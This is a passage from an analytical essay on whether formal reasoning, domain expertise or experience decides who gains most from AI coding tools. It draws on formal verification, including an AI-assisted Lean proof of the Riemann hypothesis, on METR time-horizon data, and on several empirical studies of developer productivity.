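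In the shop, a model may be able to predict which discount rule shopkeepers usually mean. But logic can't settle whether keeping members happy is worth £5,000 a week, because that is a judgment that depends on what this shopkeeper wants.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same three economists model how a gap could first shrink and then grow. A worker improves a product step by step. Before each step, the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ and otherwise stops. If each improvement is worth M after the cost of making it, the expected value of the work is γM/(1 − γ).

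Suppose a skilled coder has a γ of 0.8 and makes improvements worth 5 each. The expected value of the coder's work is 0.8 × 5 ÷ 0.2 = 20. A shop manager who understands the customers better has a γ of 0.9 but codes badly, so each improvement is worth only 1 and the total is 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 9. A modest AI tool that helps only weak coders might raise the manager's improvements to 2 each, which would bring the manager's total to 18 and narrow the gap from 11 to 2. With a much better tool, both make improvements worth 6. The coder's total is then 24 and the manager's is 54, so the manager leads by 30.

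The numbers are invented, but they show how the gap could widen later even if early studies find that AI narrows it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that evidence of AI reducing inequality may come from the early stage. The model leaves open what makes someone good at spotting improvements. It could equally be years of serving customers or a habit of asking which cases a rule leaves out.

Agrawal has also said, in an interview published as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. The argument doesn't depend on so strong a claim, and in the economists' own model generative AI can supply some judgment. An AI trained on how hundreds of shops treat their members could suggest a sensible policy. The shopkeeper would still have to approve it, but approving a policy takes less skill than inventing one. But Agrawal and colleagues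 point out that full automation requires people to specify their judgment in advance. Before an agent can work unattended, the shopkeeper has to specify what they would want in each case.

### Telling the views apart

Suppose a firm asks two people to build an invoicing program with the same coding agent. One is an accountant who is poor at working out which cases a rule covers, and the other is a logician who has never sent an invoice. People who believe the claim about formal reasoning should expect the logician to produce the better program, at least if the invoices have many unusual cases. People who think domain expertise matters more should expect the accountant's to be better. People who expect AI to narrow skill gaps should expect two similar programs, both close to what a professional would have built.

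Giving the same two people a second task would be more informative. If they had to build a program that schedules hospital shifts, the accountant would lose the advantage of knowing the subject, but the logician's skill should carry over.

Pay data can also separate the views, but only if they distinguish people by experience, domain expertise and reasoning skill. If AI narrows skill gaps, the extra pay for experienced programmers should shrink as more people become able to do the work. If domain expertise matters most, firms should be giving more software work to people from their accounts departments and paying more for knowledge of their industry. The claim about formal reasoning implies that careful reasoners earn more than others with the same experience in the same industry. A rise in senior engineers' pay would count against narrowing, but it wouldn't show whether reasoning or domain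 expertise caused it, since senior engineers are likely to have more of both.

Part of the difficulty is that the two skills often work together. Domain experts are supposed to be good at judging whether a result is right, but the shopkeeper knew everything about the shop and would still have approved the ambiguous rule. A domain expert can recognise a wrong answer in a particular case, but someone has to raise that case first.

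Reasoning has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the conditions someone has thought to include. Suppose a customer over 65 who isn't a member buys goods for £120, gets the discount and then returns a £40 item, which brings the order below £100. Working carefully through the table of eight kinds of customer won't raise the question of whether the customer should keep the discount, because none of the three conditions mentions returns. Anyone who has worked in a shop would probably think of it. But adding returns as a yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases to 16, and somebody has to work out which of them need an answer. A model trained on the code of many shops may bring up returns before either the shopkeeper or the logician does.

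## The case that AI will take over formal reasoning too

If a model can ask about returns before the shopkeeper or the logician thinks of them, it is already doing some of the work that people were supposed to keep. Some observers expect AI to do the rest. They think studying logic is a poor way to stay ahead of AI, because machines learn logic more easily than almost anything else.

The reason is that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This requires a scorer that is fast and hard to fool. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, credits this training with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the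 answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because nobody can quickly confirm a good choice. A proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof, is close to an ideal scorer because it rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, whereas a faulty program may pass ten tests by luck.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky was worried about AI that improves AI, not about programmers' jobs, but his prediction would also cover formal reasoning, which is one of the easiest parts of a programmer's work to test.

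### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

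On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

In a short note released with the code, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work towards the matching situation in the full problem. Claude then made many of the decisive suggestions, such as how long a chain of mathematical constructions the argument should use. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. His timeline starts with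 a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. This is one participant's account, and in it he credits himself with the direction and Claude with much of the reasoning.

Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
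2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the work on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that Lean proofs normally use.

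Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this, and people are still working to understand it now that the proof has been certified. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with help from several AI models, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks too. By contrast, when Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function earlier in the year, two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument while Claude and another employee put it into Lean.

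Claude could already translate a known argument into Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September it took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job people had expected to take years. When Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification common, a specialist still had to guide the writing of proofs. Less than a year later, the ability to write proofs can no longer keep programmers scarce.

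### From theorems to ordinary programs

Proving that a program meets a formal specification is the same kind of work as proving a theorem, but it usually involves more cases and takes less insight. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and had AI models write programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, while Lean leaves more of them to whoever writes the proof. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

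These results come from models more than a year old, and a system that can produce millions of valid lines of Lean should do much better. But most of the specifications describe short functions, and a large program has many of them. If a model has an independent 96% chance of proving each function, it will prove all 50 functions in a program on the first attempt only about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13). On average two proofs will fail, but the proof assistant identifies them, so the agent can go back and try again. Gorman's unattended agent, building 20 features in a row, had no such signal when one of them went wrong.

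AI has also caught up with people on coding that involves no proof. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The time horizon, meaning how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it, was about an hour in March 2025. It now reaches up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

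The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. METR's method treats the time people need for each task as precisely known, although some estimates rest on a few attempts or none that succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling rate changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

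### What a proof leaves open

In all these successes, somebody had already defined what counts as success. Suppose a firm wants a program that sorts a list, and the formal specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. A proof that the program meets its specification would be valid, even though the program is useless.

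The obvious fix is to require the output to contain the same items as the input. But "the same items" has two meanings, and a program that nobody would use can satisfy even the stricter one.

| What the specification requires | A program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list | nothing |
| In order, and any number found in one list is also in the other | Drops repeats | 1, 3 |
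| In order, and each number occurs as often as in the input | Tries every arrangement until one is in order | 1, 3, 3 |

The last program is correct but can be very slow. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a computer trying a billion a second could take 77 years. If speed matters, the specification has to cover speed too.

Anybody would reject the empty list. The program that drops repeats is harder to judge, because the right answer depends on what the numbers represent. Dropping the second 3 loses a payment if the numbers are payments, but it avoids a duplicate letter if they are customer numbers for a mailing. Formal reasoning shows that the second specification permits this program, but only someone who knows what the list is for can decide whether it should.

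The Riemann hypothesis needed the same care. The zeta function has infinitely many zeros off the line, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so a formal statement that didn't exclude them would be false. One that excluded too much would be easier to prove but would no longer be Riemann's hypothesis. Lean also gives every function a value everywhere, so Mathlib's statement excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined. The first and third items on the volunteers' list are meant to catch such mistakes, which checking the proof would not reveal.

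Mathematicians had a great advantage here because they had agreed for well over a century on what the hypothesis meant. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had also described its formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so the people who wrote the statement were not the ones trying to prove it. By contrast, a shopkeeper has often never settled what a discount rule means, and the same model may write the specification, the program and the proof in one afternoon.

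### How much formal skill the decision takes

Checking a specification by reading its formal notation takes training. Kleppmann suggests that AI agents could instead translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the loss of some subtleties a manageable risk. In the sorting example, "The output is in order and contains the same items as the input" is a fair translation of both the second and the third specification in the table, so someone who approved that sentence would not know which specification they had approved.

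People without training find it easier to judge results, as they do with the test cases from the system Brooker describes. A model could go further and search for the strangest program that still meets a draft specification, then show what that program does: "For the list 3, 1, 3, this would return 1, 3. Is that acceptable?"

The difficulty is choosing which results to show. A patient shopkeeper could check all eight cases of the discount rule. But a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 cases, and anyone asked to check that many will start approving them without reading them. Someone has to pick the few that matter. The shopkeeper needs no formal skill if the model picks well, but if it leaves out the case that matters, the shopkeeper will not notice, and the program will still come with a valid proof.

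A vague request can get a working program from AI, but it is easy to misread the result. Bernard Sufrin, an emeritus fellow at Oxford, wanted to hire a student to build a program that teaches logic by letting users point and click their way through proofs. He thought AI couldn't do it. *LEAPing into the Future of Coding*, an April 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how the blog's author gave Claude a single prompt of about fifteen words and had a working prototype an hour later, after Claude had written 78 test cases and corrected the program until it passed them all. Sufrin was impressed, but replied that the design was a standard one, that the words "proof by pointing" had led Claude to a published paper with the details, and that the program didn't handle the rules for "all" and "some". A short request works when the rest of the specification is already written down,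 and here the paper in effect supplied much of it.

A reader of the blog then typed in "p or not p", which is always true, and "p and not p", which is always false. The program displayed both in the same form, and the reader concluded that it could prove false statements. It had only displayed what the user was supposed to prove, and someone pointed out that nobody can complete the second proof. The reader answered that the program should have made this clear. That is a fair complaint, and a better explanation on the screen would probably have prevented the mistake. But even a reader of a blog about theoretical computer science mistook a correct display for an error because of one unfamiliar convention.

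A better test would give AI-drafted specifications with planted gaps to people with and without formal training, let both groups question the model, and count the gaps each group caught. If the counts were similar, AI would have made the training unnecessary for finding such gaps. If the trained group caught more, repeating the test with each new model would show whether that group's lead was shrinking.

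### How long people keep a part

Two figures from autumn 2026 seem to conflict. Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic said in a securities filing that month that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

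DeepMind counted the changes in which a person took any part, while Anthropic counted how much of the code the model wrote. One firm could truthfully report both a high rate of human involvement and a high share of AI-written code. For example, a firm might make 100 changes of 100 lines each, with agents making 12 of them alone and a person directing the agent in the other 88. If the person writes 10 lines of each of those 88 changes and the agent writes 90, people took part in 88% of the changes, but AI wrote 9,120 of the 10,000 lines, or 91%. DeepMind also said that AI wrote most of its production code.

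DeepMind's figure is more relevant here, but it doesn't show what the people contributed. Someone steering an agent may be pointing out a case that the instructions missed, which takes formal reasoning, or may only be telling it which database to use. Some may be approving work because company rules require a person to. The figure also describes a single moment. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

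Outsiders can't easily tell how much the models do on their own. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on METR's word.

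People who expect the human part to disappear soon can point to the trend and to forecasts about mathematics that proved too cautious. METR estimates that its horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, as Williams notes. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

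Their opponents reply that such tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work with METR-style horizons projected from the models' benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the trend by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's doubling time. But Naam says the gap is growing, which would mean that models are improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmarks, and the delay would lengthen.

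Williams also raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and code. METR's own tests give this some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test is close to writing a specification, because it means deciding in advance what will count as success. So the models, which usually match skilled people when given a goal, were much weaker at setting one. However, Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

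## Which developers gain most from AI coding tools

If AI is better at reaching a goal than at setting one, developers who set goals well should already be gaining more from it than their colleagues. Several large studies compare developers' gains, but they group people by experience, seniority or past activity rather than by how well they reason. Some find that AI helps beginners most, while others find that it helps veterans most.

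A gap can also narrow in relative terms while widening in absolute terms. Suppose a novice finishes 2 tasks a week and a veteran 10, and AI raises these numbers to 4 and 15. The novice gains 100% and the veteran 50%, so the veteran goes from doing 5 times as much as the novice to 3.75 times as much. But the veteran's lead grows from 8 tasks a week to 11. Researchers mostly report percentages, which would show this gap narrowing.

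Many of the studies use records from GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. A repository holds one project's code. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a request for other people to review changes and merge them into the project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

### Autocomplete and chat tools, 2022 to 2024

The first experiments used a single small task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The researchers thought the tool might help people move into software careers.

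*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. Each company gave Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, to some randomly chosen developers before the rest. Those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. Results also varied across the three trials, according to the version published in *Management Science*.

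Low take-up explains part of the uncertainty. In Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 brought the figure to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early that April because developers in the comparison group wanted the tool too.

Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it, though Cui and colleagues call the evidence for this "suggestive". Only Microsoft supplied hiring dates and job levels. Hiring dates measure only time at Microsoft, so a programmer who joined last month after twenty years elsewhere counts as a recent hire. That programmer might be excellent and still gain from Copilot because the programming language is new to them.

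Copilot also changed how experienced developers spent their time. Hoffmann and colleagues studied open-source maintainers, who look after publicly available software, as GitHub gave them access to Copilot in stages. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports that the maintainers shifted effort from managing projects to coding. Counting their code would show a gain even if the projects suffered from getting less management.

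Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied about 14,000 developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI undetected. Twenty-one to thirty weeks after subscribing, the subscribers made 36% more commits than their matches. The quarter of developers who had been least active before subscribing gained 85%, and the most active quarter gained 21%.

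*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* of 160,097 developers in six countries, found the opposite. Its data end in December 2024, before coding agents became common, so it mostly covers autocomplete and chat tools.

To recognise AI-written code, the researchers trained a classifier on functions (self-contained pieces of a program) written by people and by AI. Most of the human functions date from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce the AI functions, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time. The researchers ran it on 5 million Python functions and compared each American developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use.

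By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that a developer who went from no AI to 29% would make 3.6% more commits. Senior developers accounted for all of this gain, with a 6.2% increase, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. Yet the newest GitHub users relied on AI most, using it to write 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

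The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern of use and noted that, other things being equal, it would narrow the gap between junior and senior workers. But the juniors got less out of the tool, so use alone can be a misleading measure of who gains.

Daniotti has since said that "beginners hardly benefit at all", in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That claim is stronger than the data support, because beginners could still benefit by an amount too small to detect. The classifier's mistakes also pull the estimated gains towards zero, and if it makes more mistakes on beginners' code, it will understate their gains more.

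Demirer et al. and Daniotti et al. both counted commits on GitHub, so a difference in output measure can't explain why they disagree. But one grouped developers by years on GitHub and the other by number of commits. A developer who joined ten years ago and makes one commit every two weeks counts as experienced by the first measure and among the least active by the second. If AI mainly helps experienced people who had little time to code, both studies could be right.

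### Coding agents

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor's coding agent, which appeared in November 2024, using data from 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations (described in Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*). After Cursor made the agent its default, 24 organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more code changes a week, relative to the trend in 8 organisations that didn't use it. Reversals of merged code did not rise significantly over the next six months. The comparison group is small, and the 39% is an average over all developers, so it doesn't show which developers gained.

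Sarkar measured how often individual developers accepted the code the agent wrote. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted it about 6% more often, relative to the average. If the average developer accepted 50 of every 100 suggestions, the more experienced one would accept 53. With autocomplete, junior developers accepted more than experienced ones.

The more experienced developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before code, and people who planned first accepted more of the resulting code. According to LeadDev, Sarkar suggests that agents may be moving the work from typing code to giving instructions. If so, being able to specify what code should do would matter more with agents than it did with autocomplete.

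But accepting code is a poor measure of skill. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, which probably doesn't mean that designers are better at programming with agents. They may have asked for easier things or checked less. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, Schulz suggests that experienced developers may accept more code because they handle the agent better, feel more confident judging its code, or work on tasks with clearer boundaries. The third reason is not a skill, and the second is one only if the confidence is justified.

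Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers gained most from agents too, at least in percentages. They studied people who took up Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's agents during 2025. Commits that the developers made themselves or with an agent they supervised rose by 109%, with increases of 217% for the least active quarter and 62% for the most active quarter.

Because the groups started so far apart, the percentages give only part of the picture.

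| Developers, by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week | Commits a week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | about 0.9 | about 1.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | about 12.8 | about 33.5 |

Before adopting AI coding tools, the most active developers made about 50 times as many commits as the least active. Afterward, they made about 26 times as many, but their lead grew from about 20 commits a week to about 32. The figures after adoption are approximate because they are based on an average of each person's percentage gain.

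People often take up a new tool when they are about to start a burst of work, which would exaggerate any measured gain. To estimate this effect, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way everywhere, was associated with a lasting 23% rise. Even if that entire rise came from timing, most of the 109% gain would remain.

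In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), METR measured how long developers took to finish tasks rather than how much code they produced. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, longer code or smaller pull requests could not be mistaken for higher productivity.

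The tasks took 19% longer with AI, mostly Cursor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Such a large error is a reason to distrust any comparison based on developers' own estimates of their gains.

All 16 developers were experienced, so the trial can't show whether AI narrowed or widened a gap. It does show that experience did not guarantee a gain from the tools of early 2025. The developers knew their code so well that the AI may have had little to add, which would fit the idea that it helps most where knowledge is missing. Also, only 44% of them had used the tool, Cursor, before.

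A follow-up from August 2025 included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 report, METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 10% instead of 50%.

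METR therefore thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. It is probably losing the developers who use AI most and expect the most from it, and if they differ from the rest in skill, its trial will also misjudge who gains.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The more people knew about the problem they were working on, the more work Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. A session counted as successful if the person achieved what they set out to do and there was evidence of it, such as passing tests. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers.

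The equal success rates support the view that knowledge of the problem matters more than training as a programmer, though Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people believe anyone can use it. People also choose their own goals, so equal success rates don't mean equal output. An accountant who automates a spreadsheet and an engineer who rebuilds a payment system each count as one success.

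### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| Study | Tools | How it sorts developers | What it counts | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | Time at the company and job level | Pull requests | Less experienced |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete in 2022, agents in 2025 | Commits before adopting | Commits | Less active, in percentages |
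| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chat, to 2024 | Years on GitHub | Commits | Senior |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Years of work experience | Agent code accepted | More experienced |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, 2025–26 | Domain expertise | Successful sessions | More expert |

The change of tool is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit two of the studies. Daniotti and colleagues found that senior developers gained more even before agents were common, and Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers gained more from every generation of tool. The explanation does fit Sarkar's reversal between Cursor's two features, which suggests that beginners might manage autocomplete but struggle with agents. With autocomplete, a developer only has to judge the next few lines, while an agent needs instructions for a whole task.

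Gains also depend on the task. Becker and colleagues point out that Peng's developers could see the tests their web server had to pass, and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. A beginner with such a task doesn't have to specify anything. This fits the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that novices gained more mainly on simple tasks. The review also found that people gain more when they know the project and judge their own abilities accurately. Both conditions would tend to favour experienced staff on complex work, although the 16 developers in METR's trial knew their projects very well and were still slower with AI tools.

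Speed comparisons can't include tasks that developers couldn't do without AI, because there is no earlier time to compare with. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster, but 37% described work that had been out of reach or not worth attempting. Beginners may have more tasks that were out of reach than veterans do, in which case a study of familiar tasks would understate beginners' gains.

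It is harder to assess how the gain varies with length of use, because the tools change while people learn them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed developers at one company for 28 months, notes that earlier field studies observed a fixed model over a shorter period. Demirer and colleagues found that commits jump when people first try an agent, fall back and then settle. For Claude Code, the gain was 186% in the first ten weeks, 140% in the next ten and 199% in the ten after that.

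The late rise seems to come more from better models than from practice. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain declined and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A two-month trial could therefore have found quite different gains depending on when it began. It is unclear whether experienced developers learn to use agents faster than beginners, because the gains by experience and the gains over time come from separate analyses.

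### Code written and software shipped

How a study measures output may matter even more than which tool it examines. *Evolving with AI* (2026) measured productivity by the number of characters typed, and found that developers who used AI added 587 characters a month while those who didn't added 75. But this measure rates a developer who writes a program in 200 lines as more productive than a colleague who does the same work in 100.

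Demirer and colleagues followed the effect of supervised agents from lines of code to finished software.

| What they counted | Change with supervised agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% |
| Files changed | +187% |
| Commits | +109% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +26% |
| Releases | +20% |

The economists explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the supply of code rises by a factor of A, the next stage's output rises by a factor of (θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is how strongly that stage initially depended on the code.

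If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by about 21%. Eight times as much raises it by about 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Once code is plentiful, only more or better effort at the later stages can raise output further, so a developer who is twice as productive at those stages produces twice as much. Developers A and B, who differed only in specifying and checking, were in this situation once AI did the writing.

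This is the strongest evidence in these studies for one part of the claim about formal reasoning, namely that the work left to people now limits how much software gets finished. It doesn't show who does that work well. Reviewing and releasing software takes tact, time and knowledge of what customers want as well as formal reasoning, and the model combines all of it into one kind of effort.

The 217% gain among developers who had previously been least active is measured in commits, so it may have led to few finished programs. Releases are a rougher measure than commits, because most developers make none in a given period and the economists had to leave those people out. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months after launch. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have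 found them yet.

Developers' gains also depend on whether their code is easy to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Choudhuri and colleagues summarise the result as a short-term gain in speed alongside more complicated code and more warnings from automatic checks, which contributed to a later slowdown. But the evidence on quality is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites a controlled experiment in which developers who later had to change code written with AI found it no harder to maintain. If beginners' code causes more trouble later, a study that measures only commits or pull requests will overstate their gains.

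### Who ends up on top

AI could raise everyone's output without changing who succeeds. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for such a change in the careers of people who publish open-source packages, pieces of code that other programs build on. They measured the success of each piece of work by how many other packages came to depend on it, then estimated how much of the variation in success came from lasting differences between people and how much from luck or from one success leading to the next. The share due to lasting differences should fall if AI narrowed the gap between people and rise if AI multiplied the advantage of those already ahead.

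For 421 people with careers both before 2020 and after the start of 2023, the share rose from 0.29 to 0.38. But careers change with age even without AI, and the share also rose by 0.06 in a comparison group whose two periods both fell before generative AI. After allowing for ageing, Ibrahim and Zaki estimate a change of about +0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.23), so they found no detectable change in how success is divided.

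The interval is wide enough to allow either a large narrowing or a large widening. Ageing alone would have raised the share from 0.29 to about 0.35, so the result is compatible with a share anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.58 in the AI era. The study also compares periods rather than AI users with non-users, because the public record doesn't show who used AI. All 421 developers were already established, so the newcomers whom AI might have helped most are missing. The lasting differences also include reputation, since other developers may adopt a package because a well-known person wrote it.

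### What experience leaves out

Sorting developers by experience could hide a large effect of reasoning, or even reverse it. Suppose a company has 100 senior and 100 junior developers, 60 of the seniors and 40 of the juniors reason precisely, and AI raises the output of precise reasoners by 20% and does nothing for anyone else. On average, the seniors gain 12% and the juniors 8%, a difference of only 4 points, although precise reasoners gain 20 points more than everyone else. The trials that Cui and colleagues analysed could not have detected a 4-point difference, since even their estimate for all developers together had a standard error of about 10 points.

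Suppose that AI also gives every junior an extra 10%, because it explains libraries that the seniors already know. The juniors then gain 18% on average, and the seniors still gain 12%. A study comparing the two groups would find that AI narrows the gap between juniors and seniors, although precise reasoners still gain 20 points more than colleagues at the same level. The larger gains for less experienced developers in the Copilot trials are therefore compatible with the claim about formal reasoning.

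Larger gains for senior developers don't show that they are better at checking AI-written code. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors may understand this code and spot its mistakes more quickly. This is a plausible guess, but their data contain only code and dates. In support, they cite Hoffmann and colleagues, who found a shift from coordinating to coding. That is a change in how people spend their time and doesn't show that they catch more errors.

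If senior developers do catch more errors, some may do it by working through the cases a function has to handle, and others by recognising bugs they have seen before. Only the first method uses formal reasoning, and a developer's years of experience don't show which method they use. Experience doesn't ensure careful reading either, since most of the professionals who disagreed about what "if" meant in a requirement had years of practice. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of experience, researchers would have to test reasoning directly and compare people with the same experience.

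## Whether reasoning ability predicts success with AI tools

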